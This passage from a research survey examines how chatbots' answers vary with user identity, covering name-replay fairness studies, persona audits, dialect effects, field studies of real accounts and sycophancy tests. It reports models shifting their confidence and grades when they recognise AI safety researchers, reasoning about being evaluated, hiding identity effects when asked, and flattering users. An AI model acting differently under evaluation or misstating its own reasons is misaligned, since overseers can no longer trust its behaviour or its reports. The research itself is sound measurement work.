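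Suppose generating a new answer costs two cents and scoring any answer costs one cent. Scoring 100,000 logged answers would cost $1,000, and replaying all their prompts with four new answers each would cost another $12,000. Replaying a random tenth of the prompts would cost only $1,200, but the standard error would be about 3.2 times as large if the survey rule carries over, which it can do only roughly. A sensible compromise, again a proposal, is to use all the logged answers to estimate total differences between users and the replayed tenth to estimate context effects.

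The replayed tenth must be random. If the researcher chooses short prompts because they take less compute, the result applies only to short prompts. Rare but important topics, such as self-harm, may hardly appear in a random tenth. The researcher can replay a larger share of prompts on those topics and give each one less weight in the overall average.

### OpenAI's study of names

OpenAI ran a large replay in 2024 that varied only the user's first name. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues) reports that ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of a user's chats at the time. The name usually came from the memory feature or custom instructions, so the researchers could insert a different one in the same place.

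The researchers used the first messages of real English chats that ChatGPT Plus subscribers sent between late 2023 and January 9, 2024. They used a language model to help define 66 common tasks in nine domains, such as writing a cover letter (employment) or debugging code (technology). When the model sorted 11.4 million messages, about 30% fit one of the tasks. The researchers kept up to 20,000 messages per task and another 100,000 drawn at random from all topics, for a total of 1.1 million distinct prompts.

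For gender, the researchers used the 15 most common names given to American girls since 1960 and the 15 most common given to boys, such as Jennifer and Michael. For race, they used another 320 names, 40 for each combination of two genders and four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White). They sent each prompt to the model with two random names from each group, which gave four pairs of answers for every comparison between two groups.

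The main outcome was a net rate: how often a pair of answers reflected a harmful stereotype, minus how often a pair reflected the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues subtract the reverse rate because chance alone can produce pairs that look stereotyped. For example, one user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose ChatGPT picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In 25% of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another 25%, it will be the other way round, so the net rate is 25% − 25% = 0.

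If the name does matter, the net rate has a simple meaning. Let F be the probability that a woman's name gets the education answer, and M the same probability for a man's name. Then:

net rate = F(1 − M) − (1 − F)M = F − M

With probabilities of 60% and 40%, the forward rate is 36%, the reverse rate is 16%, and the net rate is 20%, which equals the difference between the two probabilities. The net rate is therefore a difference in means, so shifts in opposite directions on different prompts can cancel out. However, the researchers rarely saw prompts where the answers went against the stereotype.

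Reverse pairs were about a tenth as common as forward pairs across the 66 tasks. If the stereotyped pairs had arisen by chance, the two would have been about equally common.

GPT-4o judged the pairs of answers. When the researchers told it which answer had gone to a man and which to a woman, it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. It often did so again when they swapped the two labels, which is a contradiction. They fixed this by hiding who had received each answer and asking the judge whether the two answers differed in a stereotyped way and, if so, which one a woman would stereotypically get. A pair counted as forward only if the judge's guess matched the real assignment.

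The judge tended to favour one answer position, so the researchers showed it each pair in both orders. They also replaced users' names in the answers with a neutral marker. They analysed refusals separately because ChatGPT sometimes refused a request under one name and not another by chance. Such refusals cancel out in the net rate, but if they occur 1% of the time, detecting a stereotype rate of 0.1% among them takes a very large sample.

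On random prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models tested. The rate varied a lot by task and was highest for open-ended writing. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% when asked to write a story, while every other model stayed below 1% on every task. Rates were about twice as high when the user's name came from memory as when it came from custom instructions. In four of the models, rates fell to about a fifth of their earlier level after reinforcement learning, the final stage of training, which rewards preferred answers.

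The judge also scored answers from GPT-4o mini for accuracy, clarity and seven other aspects of quality. The scores did not differ significantly by gender or race across 100,000 prompts.

Other differences were small but consistent. When the judge compared GPT-4o mini's answers to women's and men's names, it picked the answer to the woman's name as having simpler language 52.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For career advice, it picked the answer to the woman's name as friendlier 53.5% of the time. In stories, the main character was slightly more likely to share the user's apparent gender.

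To check the judge, the researchers showed about 50 pairs of answers for each kind of rating to 40 or 50 people per pair:

| What the judge rated | Correlation with people's average rating | Same direction as people |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90% |
| Black–White stereotypes | 0.76 | 74% |
| Asian–White stereotypes | 0.75 | 68% |
| Hispanic–White stereotypes | 0.34 | 42% |
| More technical terms | 0.67 | 76% |
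| Simpler language | 0.48 | 58% |

The gender results are therefore the most reliable, and the finding about simpler language is weakly supported. Even the correlation of 0.86 may overstate how well the judge agrees with people, because the researchers chose pairs from across the whole range of its ratings. People and models agree more easily on extreme cases than on the nearly identical answers that make up most of the data.

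The low headline rate covers only harmful stereotypes, not every effect of a name on ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary of the study, reports that less than 1% of the differences between answers to different names reflected harmful stereotypes. The rate therefore leaves out nearly all the differences, though many of those must be sampling noise. The product's own instructions may also have kept the effect small. When ChatGPT passed custom instructions to the model, it added that the user's profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests and that the model should mention it only when directly related. A researcher who inserts a name without that text isn't testing ChatGPT as it was deployed.

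OpenAI published this wording so that others could run similar tests, and it made the method part of its standard evaluations. Its safety report on GPT-5.5 and its report on GPT-5.6 both have a section on first-person fairness. The original figures describe models that OpenAI has long since replaced, but the net measure works for any model.

### Large effects for a few people

The name study compared groups, so a large effect on one person would have disappeared in the average. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published *User awareness in frontier models*, which measures shifts for individual identities. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which includes the e-mail address of the user's account in the model's input. They added a folder with the user's name and a memory file with the user's name and employer or job. Their 280 identities came in four groups of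 70:

- well-known people in AI, with a focus on safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers
- celebrities from outside AI, such as actors and athletes
- invented ordinary Americans, such as a fast food worker

Claude did four tasks for each identity. It predicted what it would do in an ethical dilemma and said how confident it was. It also estimated its chance of solving very hard exam questions, graded other answers from 1 to 10, and responded to requests that might or might not be harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading and Claude Sonnet 5 did the rest. Each task used the same set of about 100 items for every identity, and the model answered each item once per identity.

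A shift in this study is an identity's average score minus the average for the 70 ordinary users. To decide whether a shift is larger than chance would produce, the researchers compare it with the spread among those 70 users. For confidence in the dilemmas, the spread has a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, and sampling noise accounts for roughly half of the variance.

The average shifts for well-known people in AI were small. Claude was 1.4 points less confident about its own behavior, put its chance of solving the exam questions 1.5 points lower, and gave grades 0.11 points lower. Its answers shifted in the same direction, but less, for the invented people with the same employers, so the employer explains part of the effect and the name adds to it. Fame alone does not explain the effect, because Claude's confidence barely changed for celebrities from outside AI when the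 researchers repeated that task with reasoning turned off.

A few names produced much larger shifts. When the user was identified as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average ordinary user. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests under her name as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to do so when the user was identified as the linguist Emily Bender. AI safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall shifts. Zhong and colleagues emphasise that these results are about how models react to names, not about the people themselves.

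They also subtracted the sampling noise to estimate how much the identities in each group really differed. This gives a user variance component, although it comes from an experiment rather than a log. The shares in this table follow from their published figures, assuming that single answers are equally noisy for both groups:

| Measure | SD, ordinary users | SD, well-known in AI | Share of variance, ordinary users | Share of variance, well-known in AI |
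|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own behavior | 0.44 points | 1.54 points | 0.9% | 10.5% |
| Grades from 1 to 10 | 0.049 | 0.083 | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| Estimated chance of solving a question | 0.34 points | 1.14 points | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Refusals | 1.83 points | 2.52 points | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Suspicion | 1.04 points | 3.71 points | 0.1% | 1.8% |

For ordinary users, ρ is around 0.01 or less, similar to a typical interviewer effect. These shares leave out differences between questions and the user-by-question interaction, which counts as noise when there is only one answer per item. That interaction was not always negligible. After allowing for each identity's general severity, 28 of the 100 grading items ranked differently for well-known people in AI than for ordinary users, compared with one item in 100 for refusals.

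The shifts are probably smaller on most other tasks. After a pilot, Zhong and colleagues continued with the tasks that showed a shift and with models that showed some of the largest shifts. They did not scale up several tasks where the pilot found no shift, which mostly had more objective answers. The items also came from benchmarks, not from users' chats.

### Other models, and what their reasoning mentions

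The researchers then compared Askell with two invented colleagues and two ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered 22 models' confidence and the grades given by 21 or 22 models, depending on how the researchers presented the answer to be graded. After correction for the number of tests, the drop in confidence was significant in 16 models, and the drop in grades was significant in 13 or 12, again depending on the presentation. No model's confidence or grades rose significantly.

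Testing a single person on many models can underestimate the problem, because different models react to different people. When Zhong and colleagues ran three of the tasks with all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, the average shifts were similar, but the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's identity produced the largest overall shift and Askell's ranked 45th.

Reading the models' reasoning would rarely have revealed these shifts. A judge model checked 14,066 of the main trials, taken from the identities with the largest shifts in either direction, and found that the reasoning mentioned who the user was in only 0.84% of them. Turning reasoning off left most of the shift in confidence in place. Older models often mentioned the user more frequently. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of its reasoning, compared with less than 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models. Gemini 3.5 Flash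 is an exception among recent models, at 63%. For closed models, researchers often see only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit such mentions.

### Personas that ask for health advice

Many audits describe the user in a sentence or two before the question. Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, wrote 12 personas aged 16, 21, 40 or 68, with three levels of medical knowledge at each age. Each persona put four questions about quitting smoking to six models, five times each. The researchers ran everything once without special instructions and once with a corrective prompt, for a total of 2,880 answers. Without the prompt, these percentages of answers named a prescription medicine for quitting:

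| Model | Age 16 | Age 21 | Age 40 | Age 68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 57% | 70% | 78% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet | 50% | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 78% | 90% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 37% | 65% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 83% | 88% | 88% |
| Grok 4.3 | 55% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

For GPT-5.5, age group accounts for about 37% of the variance in whether an answer named these medicines, far more than the figure of about 1% for ordinary users in the user awareness study. One reason is that US regulators have not approved the medicines for adolescents, which partly justifies a lower rate for teenagers. But a good answer could still name the medicines and explain why they are not the first choice at 16. The automatic scoring checked only for the names, so a warning counted the same as a recommendation.

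The result for medical knowledge is harder to justify. Five of the six models gave personas who claimed expertise fewer of seven basic facts than personas who claimed none. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet, which gave self-described experts 2.7 facts and novices 4.2. Someone who has only read a lot may overrate their knowledge and need to hear that nicotine patches exist, though a lung doctor who smokes may not. Novices were also more likely to be referred to a doctor or another authority. Gemini 2.5 Flash made such a referral in 69% of answers to novices and 26% of answers to experts.

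The corrective prompt was an instruction to give everyone the same core facts while adapting the tone. It reduced the gap between age groups to 10 points or less in every model. A smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement for teenagers, and the prompt made Grok 4.3 leave out more facts overall.

Yousefi and colleagues warn against attributing these differences to age or expertise alone, because the personas also differed in occupation and smoking history. A study can separate the effects of these traits by changing one at a time, or by combining them at random across many personas so that they are uncorrelated. Every persona, including a 68-year-old retired postal worker, also asked how to quit smoking while pregnant, which was one of the study's four questions.

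Questions with known answers make it easier to tell whether a shift is justified. Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who’s asking* describes a study at MIT that put short biographies before multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. All three models tested (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B) were less accurate when the biography suggested little education. Accuracy tended to drop most when the biography also described a non-native English speaker. A user's schooling doesn't change which answer is right, so this shift is an error. These models are old, and the result may not hold for current ones.

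### Dialect and writing style

Researchers can also leave out the description and indicate the user's identity only through how the prompt is worded. Earlier studies mostly compared African American English with standard American English. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* reports that these studies found models performed worse on African American English in several tasks, including logical and mathematical reasoning. But a study of recommendations for universities and places to live found no significant difference between the two dialects.

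*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* covers a wider range of writing, using 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. The researchers added each test question to the end of every conversation and had two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, answer it. The questions concerned medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers read the probability of "yes" directly from the model instead of sampling answers, which removes sampling noise.

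In some subject areas, the answers to more than half of the questions showed statistically significant differences between men and women or between Black and White users. But with thousands of conversations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Salary recommendations differed by just over $400 at most. The researchers also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence can change the answer most.

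Most of the shifts they found depended on the question. When they analysed all the questions in a subject area together, the estimated variance between users was often practically zero. They removed the user term from that model because it interfered with fitting. Priest's study of consumer complaints had a similar result. But an estimate of zero is only weak evidence that no user gets consistently different answers.

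Style may not account for all of these differences. Some people probably stated their age or sex in the conversation, and the groups may have talked about different things.

### Racial cues in recommendations

People often want recommendations to reflect who they are, which makes it hard to tell a stereotype from good service. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) tested several popular models with cues to four American racial groups, some stating the user's identity openly and others only hinting at it. The models gave racially stereotypical recommendations in both cases. The effect of identity was statistically significant (p < 0.001), so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the p-value doesn't measure how large the effect was.

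A shift is easier to justify when users state their identity than when they only use a particular turn of phrase, because someone who mentions being Black when asking for a film may want that to influence the answer. The models also tended to obscure the influence of identity when users asked about it, so asking an assistant why it recommended something is not a reliable way to detect a shift.

### What a replay leaves out

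Only the first message of a chat can be replayed faithfully, because the user wrote later messages in response to the assistant's earlier answers. Keeping the original first answer avoids this problem, but then that answer can't vary with the assigned identity. A language model can write new replies as the user, though they may differ from what a real user would write.

Changing only the name leaves out most of what an assistant knows about a person, such as saved notes about illnesses or a job. A small effect of names therefore does not imply a small effect of the rest of the user context. The comparison also cannot isolate race, because a name that is common among Black Americans may suggest a certain age or income as well. The name study used largely American names and only English prompts, so its results are limited evidence about other countries.

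Personal details may stand out more in invented profiles than in real ones. In the smoking study, the persona's age and background came immediately before the question and were the only personal details the model had. In a real account, the same facts might be two lines among fifty, next to a preference for metric units and a holiday plan, and the model may well give them less weight.

A vivid profile can also lead the model to reason about whether it is being tested. Zhong and colleagues stated directly that an invented user tested Claude for misaligned behavior, instead of relying on a recognisable name. For some of these users, Claude raised the possibility of an evaluation in its reasoning for 48% of answers. Turning reasoning off cut the average shift in confidence from 3.8 points to 1.7. Much of the shift therefore probably came from reasoning about the user's job or the test. A company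 could measure how much an invented profile exaggerates the shift by replaying the same prompts with users' complete saved contexts and with one-sentence summaries of them, then comparing the results.

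## Asking the same questions from real users' accounts and histories

Replay holds a question fixed by combining it with other users' contexts. The other way is to have every user ask the same question from their own account. Each account then supplies whatever the product really stores about its owner. The disadvantage is that outsiders can't see what the product sends to the model.

### Thirteen prompts in 800 accounts

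*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* describes a study of this kind from the spring of 2025, with 400 users of ChatGPT and 400 users of Google's Gemini. The researchers used Prolific, a website for paid study participants, to recruit equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men, all in the United States. Participants logged into their own accounts, pasted each of 13 prompts into a new chat and copied the answers into a survey. Half of the 1,606 people who started did not finish. Some were reluctant to create or log into an account, and others lost patience with a slow chatbot.

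Nine prompts asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films, restaurants and credit cards. Two came from MMLU and two from ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement. For comparison, the researchers sent the same prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the programming interface (API), which gives software direct access to a model without any saved user context. They measured the variety of the recommendations in sets of 100 answers:

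- **Unique options:** the number of different recommendations, from 5 if all the answers are the same to 500 if no recommendation appears twice.
- **Top-five coverage:** the average share of answers that include each of the five most popular recommendations. A lower share means more variety.
- **Entropy:** how evenly the answers divide among the options, from 1.61 (the natural logarithm of 5) to 6.21 (the logarithm of 500).

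By all three measures, the answers from real accounts varied more than the stateless answers on all nine questions, for both chatbots. For example, Tesla appeared in 93% of stateless answers about companies the user might like, but in 35% of answers from accounts. The MMLU answers also varied more, and on one question the accounts produced all four possible answers. But the researchers had deliberately picked benchmark questions on which the stateless models already gave varying answers, so most others would probably show a smaller effect.

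### What one answer per account can show

Participants asked each question only once, so the results mix differences between users with sampling noise. The Tesla figure could mean that some accounts always get the recommendation and others never do, or that every account has a 35% chance each time.

The stateless answers measure noise only in the API. *Semantic Variability of LLM-Generated Replies Across LLMs* (Hao, 2026) makes the kind of comparison that the field study lacks. Hao sent 61 messages from online teamwork to four models 100 times each, with and without the preceding conversation, and scored how similar the replies were in meaning, where identical texts score 1. Replies from the same model under the same condition had an average similarity of 0.72 to 0.80. The typical similarity between replies with the conversation and replies without it was only 0.40 to 0.45, so the conversation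 changed the replies much more than chance did. Researchers could apply this test to user-conditioned shifts by comparing the similarity of repeated answers within one account to the similarity of answers from different accounts.

The field study may still allow an estimate of the variance component V(user), though not of the interaction. The researchers released cleaned recommendations that link each participant's answers across questions, so others could check whether people who are recommended unusual films are also recommended unusual credit cards. However, some participants did not start a new chat for each question as instructed. Of 32 usable chat links that the researchers checked, four contained earlier conversation. If one answer influences the next, the result looks like a user effect.

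Comparing groups doesn't require repeated answers, because noise affects every group alike. In *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues tested the same 800 accounts for differences by gender, race and, for dating apps, sexual orientation. They measured the difference between two groups' recommendations, then shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to see how large a difference chance would produce. Most of their 22 preregistered comparisons were not significant, but both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini also suggested different credit cards and neighbourhoods. With about 200 people in each group, the tests could easily have missed small differences.

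### How the product differs from the API

Accounts and the API differ in more than the user's saved information. A product adds its own instructions, often gives the model the date and the user's location, and may search the web. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini recommended dating apps for queer people 39% of the time through the API, but only eight times (11%) in the accounts of 72 queer participants. Information about these users is unlikely to explain why they got these recommendations less often than an anonymous caller would, so something else in the product probably does.

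Location explains some of the extra variety. Excluding answers that listed only chain restaurants, participants said 59% of ChatGPT's restaurant recommendations and 81% of Gemini's were local. Memory cannot explain all of it, because 162 of the 400 ChatGPT users had no saved memories. Comparing the variety of their answers with that of the other 238 would give a rough idea of how much memory contributes, although people with saved memories probably also use the product more.

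The gap between accounts and the API therefore shows that stateless tests can misrepresent the answers people receive, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from who those people are. A small change to the design, proposed here, would help with both this problem and the lack of repeated answers. Participants would ask three questions, each twice with memory on and twice with it off, in random order. That takes 12 prompts, one fewer than in the original study. The product would stay the same throughout, and the repeated answers would show how much its responses vary by chance. Participants would have to delete each chat before starting the next, because some products search earlier chats and might otherwise reuse the first answer.

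### Simulated users compared with real accounts

Most evaluations of personalisation have relied on synthetic data, as Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, point out. The 800 accounts offer a way to check such substitutes. The researchers sent the same prompts through the API with three kinds of simulated user:

- a randomly chosen conversation from the WildChat log
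- a WildChat conversation on a subject close to the question
- an invented profile, which joined a one-line description, such as a mayor who wants to improve public health in a village, to five random facts, such as having eight grandchildren

Recommendations varied less with either kind of borrowed conversation than with real accounts, and they tended to vary most with the profiles. Even if a set of profiles matched the accounts' entropy exactly, the assistant could still recommend entirely different films.

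The simulated users also allowed a cleaner test, because both sides of the comparison used the API. The researchers put 514 MMLU questions to each model for ten simulated users with random conversations and ten with profiles, and compared the scores with those from ten plain runs. Scores varied more between simulated users than between plain runs, by about the 3.7 points that separated first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with every simulated user than in any plain run. Since the conversations were on unrelated subjects, the cause may simply be irrelevant text in the input.

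The paper also reports that for 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave an answer after at least one of the random conversations that had not appeared in ten plain runs. Some of these answers would have appeared without the conversations. An answer with a 5% chance of appearing in each run has about a 24% chance of being absent from one set of ten runs and present in the next. A second set of plain runs would show how many new answers to expect by chance.

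Prompts that state the user's identity were a much worse substitute for real accounts. Wang and colleagues borrowed a method from Kantharuban and colleagues and added a sentence asking the model to keep in mind that the user was, for example, Black. GPT-4o mini then recommended *Black Panther* to 100% of Black users and 6% of White users. Only one of the 400 real ChatGPT accounts received that recommendation, although half belonged to Black participants. With similar prompts about gender, the model recommended *Little Women* to every woman and no man, and this pattern did not appear in the real accounts either. These results are a reason to be cautious about the large differences between personas in the study of advice on quitting smoking.

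### Two weeks of 38 people's conversations

Researchers can also collect people's histories first and then put the questions to the model themselves. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students at American colleges replace their usual chatbot with one based on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. Each student had one continuous conversation, which averaged 90 messages. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, making each request three times with each student's context.

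The ten requests came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the forum had judged that all ten people had. ChatGPT rewrote the requests as everyday conflicts that any of the students might have had. One person, for example, had left a friend without a visa at an airport for 17 hours and gone to a hotel. The researchers measured the share of answers that did not suggest the user had done anything wrong, which they count as too agreeable. GPT-4o judged the answers and matched the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

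The researchers used three kinds of context. The first was a set of machine-written conversations as long as a student's history but without personal details. The second was the student's real history. The third was a memory profile, a summary of the student's personality in at most 20 sentences. The table gives the share of agreeable answers without context and the change in percentage points with each kind. Changes in brackets were not statistically significant.

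| Model | No context | Generic conversations | Real history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | (−0.6) | (+2.1) | +32.7 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −8.8 | (+4.9) | (+2.8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 | +24.7 | (−6.3) |

The regression has separate terms for men and for liberals, so the figures in the last two columns strictly describe the eight participants who were neither. Averaged over all 38, the largest increase would be about 42 points instead of 45. Llama's figures for conversations rest on fewer people because the researchers dropped contexts that made it produce gibberish, which left 17 generic contexts and 23 real histories.

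For most models, the profile had a far larger effect than the full history it summarised. The profile came with instructions to base answers on the user's personality, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information itself. To test this, a researcher could keep the instructions and supply an empty profile.

Whether GPT 5.1 is the exception depends on the analysis. In the first, neither real histories nor profiles changed its answers significantly. In a second regression that combines all the kinds of context, profiles raised its rate by 5.8 points, which is significant before correction for multiple tests. The choice of baseline matters even more. Generic conversations made GPT 5.1 less agreeable, and in the combined regression it was about 11 points more agreeable with real histories than with generic conversations, the largest such difference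 among the five models. For GPT 4.1 Mini, the difference was less than one point.

A generic conversation of equal length is the better baseline for measuring a user-conditioned shift, because any long input can change a model's behavior. It is still imperfect, since the generic conversations also covered different subjects from the students' own. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) goes further by giving a model the same 3,298 test items under 13 conditions, which vary the user's profile and a long preceding conversation independently. The model may get no profile, a matching one or somebody else's, and the conversation may be technical or fit either persona. This design can therefore separate the effect of length from that of personal content.

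Jain and colleagues found no significant differences by gender or political views, but with 38 people, this is weak evidence that none exist. Among non-liberals, for example, the estimated difference between men and others for Claude with memory profiles was −2 points, with a 95% range of roughly −12 to +7.

In the study's second task, two of the models explained policies on ten political topics. Participants rated how well two explanations matched their own views, one generated with their history and one without it. The two ratings differed 48% of the time. Two explanations generated without any history might also have often received different ratings, so this figure needs a noise baseline too.

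### Estimating the user variance from the 38 histories

Jain and colleagues collected three answers for every combination of 38 users and ten scenarios, or 1,140 answers per model for each kind of context. This complete crossed design is enough to estimate every variance component, but they did not report them. Their paper does not link to the individual answers, and they promised participants in the consent form that only aggregate results would become public. A table of the judge's 0s and 1s, without the histories, would be enough for the analysis.

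If users accounted for 2% of the variance within scenarios, the formula gives a standard error for ρ of about 1.2 percentage points with 38 users and 30 answers each. That is precise enough to detect a large user effect, but not to reliably distinguish an effect the size of a typical interviewer effect from zero.

The published standard errors give a rough estimate of how much participants' averages differ, because the researchers clustered them by participant. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with memory profiles, they imply a standard deviation of about 11 points between participants of the same gender and politics. With 30 answers each, chance alone would produce about 6.5 points. Subtracting the variance due to chance leaves a standard deviation of roughly 9 points, so one person's profile might lead to agreement 63% of the time and another's 81%.

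This remainder includes a tenth of the interaction variance as well as the general user effect, because each average covers only ten scenarios. It is also reconstructed from rounded figures, so it can't replace a proper analysis. But it suggests that the answers depend on whose profile the model receives, though the average effect of having any profile at all is several times larger.

### Experiments that randomise personalisation

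People who keep memory on may differ from people who turn it off, so simply comparing the answers the two groups get could be misleading. An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who gets a personalised chatbot. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) did this with 266 people, each of whom considered one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. One group read a fixed statement, another debated with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4o, and the third debated with a personalised version. The personalised chatbot had the participant's demographic details, a one-sentence self-description and earlier opinions, including a written argument on the same topic.

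The researchers told the chatbot to start by taking the position opposite the participant's. After at least ten minutes of debate, they had the model rate how much it agreed with the topic, given the conversation so far. On a five-point scale, the standard chatbot's rating had shifted by 1.19 points on average and the personalised one's by 1.48, while participants' opinions hardly changed.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplified the shift, but their main analysis compares each chatbot with the fixed statement, which by definition did not move. The published means and standard deviations for 84 and 82 people give a difference of 0.29 points between the two chatbots, with a standard error of 0.17 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.62. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that personalisation had any effect on the model. The task also measures how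 readily a chatbot gives up a position it was told to defend, which may have little to do with how it answers an ordinary question.

In Google DeepMind's larger trial, *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly gave each person a chatbot with no personal information, one with summaries of that person's earlier sessions, or one with a profile from a long survey. They mostly measured how people reacted, so the trial shows little about how the advice itself changed. Personalisation made no significant difference to how close people felt to the chatbot or how useful they found it.

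On the first day, the chatbot in the memory group had instructions for personalising its answers but no memories yet. Participants in that group were still 0.34 points less willing to take its advice than those in the control group, compared with 0.39 points for the survey-profile group. The researchers suggest that the instructions themselves may explain this. Such instructions might also explain the effect of the profiles in the 38-person study.

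The amount of personal information people shared also grew faster in the memory group than in the control group. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but their messages then begin to differ. A gap in later answers could come from the chatbot's memory or from what people have started to tell it, so the first messages provide the cleanest comparison.

### Switching memory off at random

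A provider could learn more than any outsider by switching memory off at random for a small fraction of real chats. Each user would then contribute answers with and without memory, from the same product, model version and date. The comparison would cover the questions people really ask, and nobody would have to paste prompts into a survey.

Suppose the assistant recommends seeing a professional in about 10% of its answers, and the provider switches memory off in 5% of a million new chats. The estimated average effect of memory on this rate would have a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points. Someone with 200 chats would have only about ten without memory, so the estimate for that person would have a standard error of about 10 points, which makes it almost useless. But with 10,000 such people, a multilevel model with a random slope for memory could detect a standard deviation of about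 2 points between users' individual effects. Some of that variation would come from differences in the questions users ask.

Switching memory off could harm someone who relies on the assistant to remember an allergy. A safer proposal is to show users the normal answer and generate the one without memory in the background. The background answers are like the stateless answers in a replay, but the provider generates them at the same time as the normal ones, so the model can't have changed or disappeared in between. Generating two answers of each kind would separate the effect of memory from noise. The provider could also remove the name, the custom instructions and the location one at a time, and include a version that keeps the instructions for personalising answers but has no memories. Users wouldn't see the background answers, so the provider would still need the live experiment to study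 how people respond and what happens later in a conversation.

No provider appears to have published either kind of experiment on live traffic. Agnes AI randomised its live chatbot's personas and published the results, but the personas changed the chatbot's manner, not the information it had about the user. Google DeepMind randomised memory, though only for recruited volunteers on set topics. OpenAI used real messages in its study of names, but only to generate new answers that the users never saw. Since companies routinely test product changes on part of their traffic, some may already have the data.

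## What sycophancy tests measure and what they miss

Most research on how assistants adapt to their users concerns sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or deferring to a user when the facts or merits do not warrant it. Sycophancy can make answers depend on who is asking, for example when an assistant endorses astrology to a believer and dismisses it to a sceptic. But an assistant can also flatter everybody equally, and many differences in how it answers different users have nothing to do with agreement.

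### Four kinds of test

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy. One pairs images with misleading statements, and the other four use text:

| Test | What varies | What stays fixed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated persona | A description of the user | The question | Whether the answer moves toward that person's likely opinion |
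| "Are you sure?" | Whether the user challenges the first answer | The question | Whether a right answer becomes wrong |
| Misleading wording | A hint, false premise or emotional cue | The underlying situation | Whether the answer goes along with it |
| Judge ratings of advice | Often nothing | – | How agreeable or flattering the judge finds the answer |

The persona test comes closest to measuring user-conditioned shift. It has the same design as the persona audits of health advice, but counts only movement toward the user's presumed opinion. Batzner and colleagues warn that it may count personalisation as sycophancy, because an explanation written for a computer scientist may be a good explanation for that reader.

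"Are you sure?" gives the model no information about who the user is. A test that uses it also needs a control, since some answers would change if the user just repeated the original question.

*SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tested misleading wording on nine open-weight models. It used eight versions of each situation, in which the user might sound confident, hesitant or distressed, or ask for reassurance. In one part of the study, asking for reassurance raised agreement with unsupported statements by 22 percentage points, while expressing distress made almost no difference. In a log, the effect of a user's habit of asking for reassurance would therefore look like an effect of who the user is.

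Judge ratings often involve no comparison between answers, so they measure how sycophantic an answer is rather than how much it shifts. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) first asks the model for an independent verdict on the user's opinion or action, using five wordings, then checks whether the model takes a different position when it answers the user. This resembles subtracting a stateless score, but it compares answers with and without a user rather than answers to different users.

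A test with real people can compare users directly. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants each faced ten economic decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with someone else. They said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and the published figures imply rates of roughly 75% and 46%. If half the users leaned each way, their leaning would account for about 9% of the variance in whether the chatbot raised a given argument.

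Most of that 9% is probably a user-by-question interaction, because the arguments a person hears depend on their leaning on the particular decision. The shift did no obvious harm. On average, talking to the chatbot moved people's choices away from their initial leanings, probably because it also gave them useful information.

### When the model should change its answer

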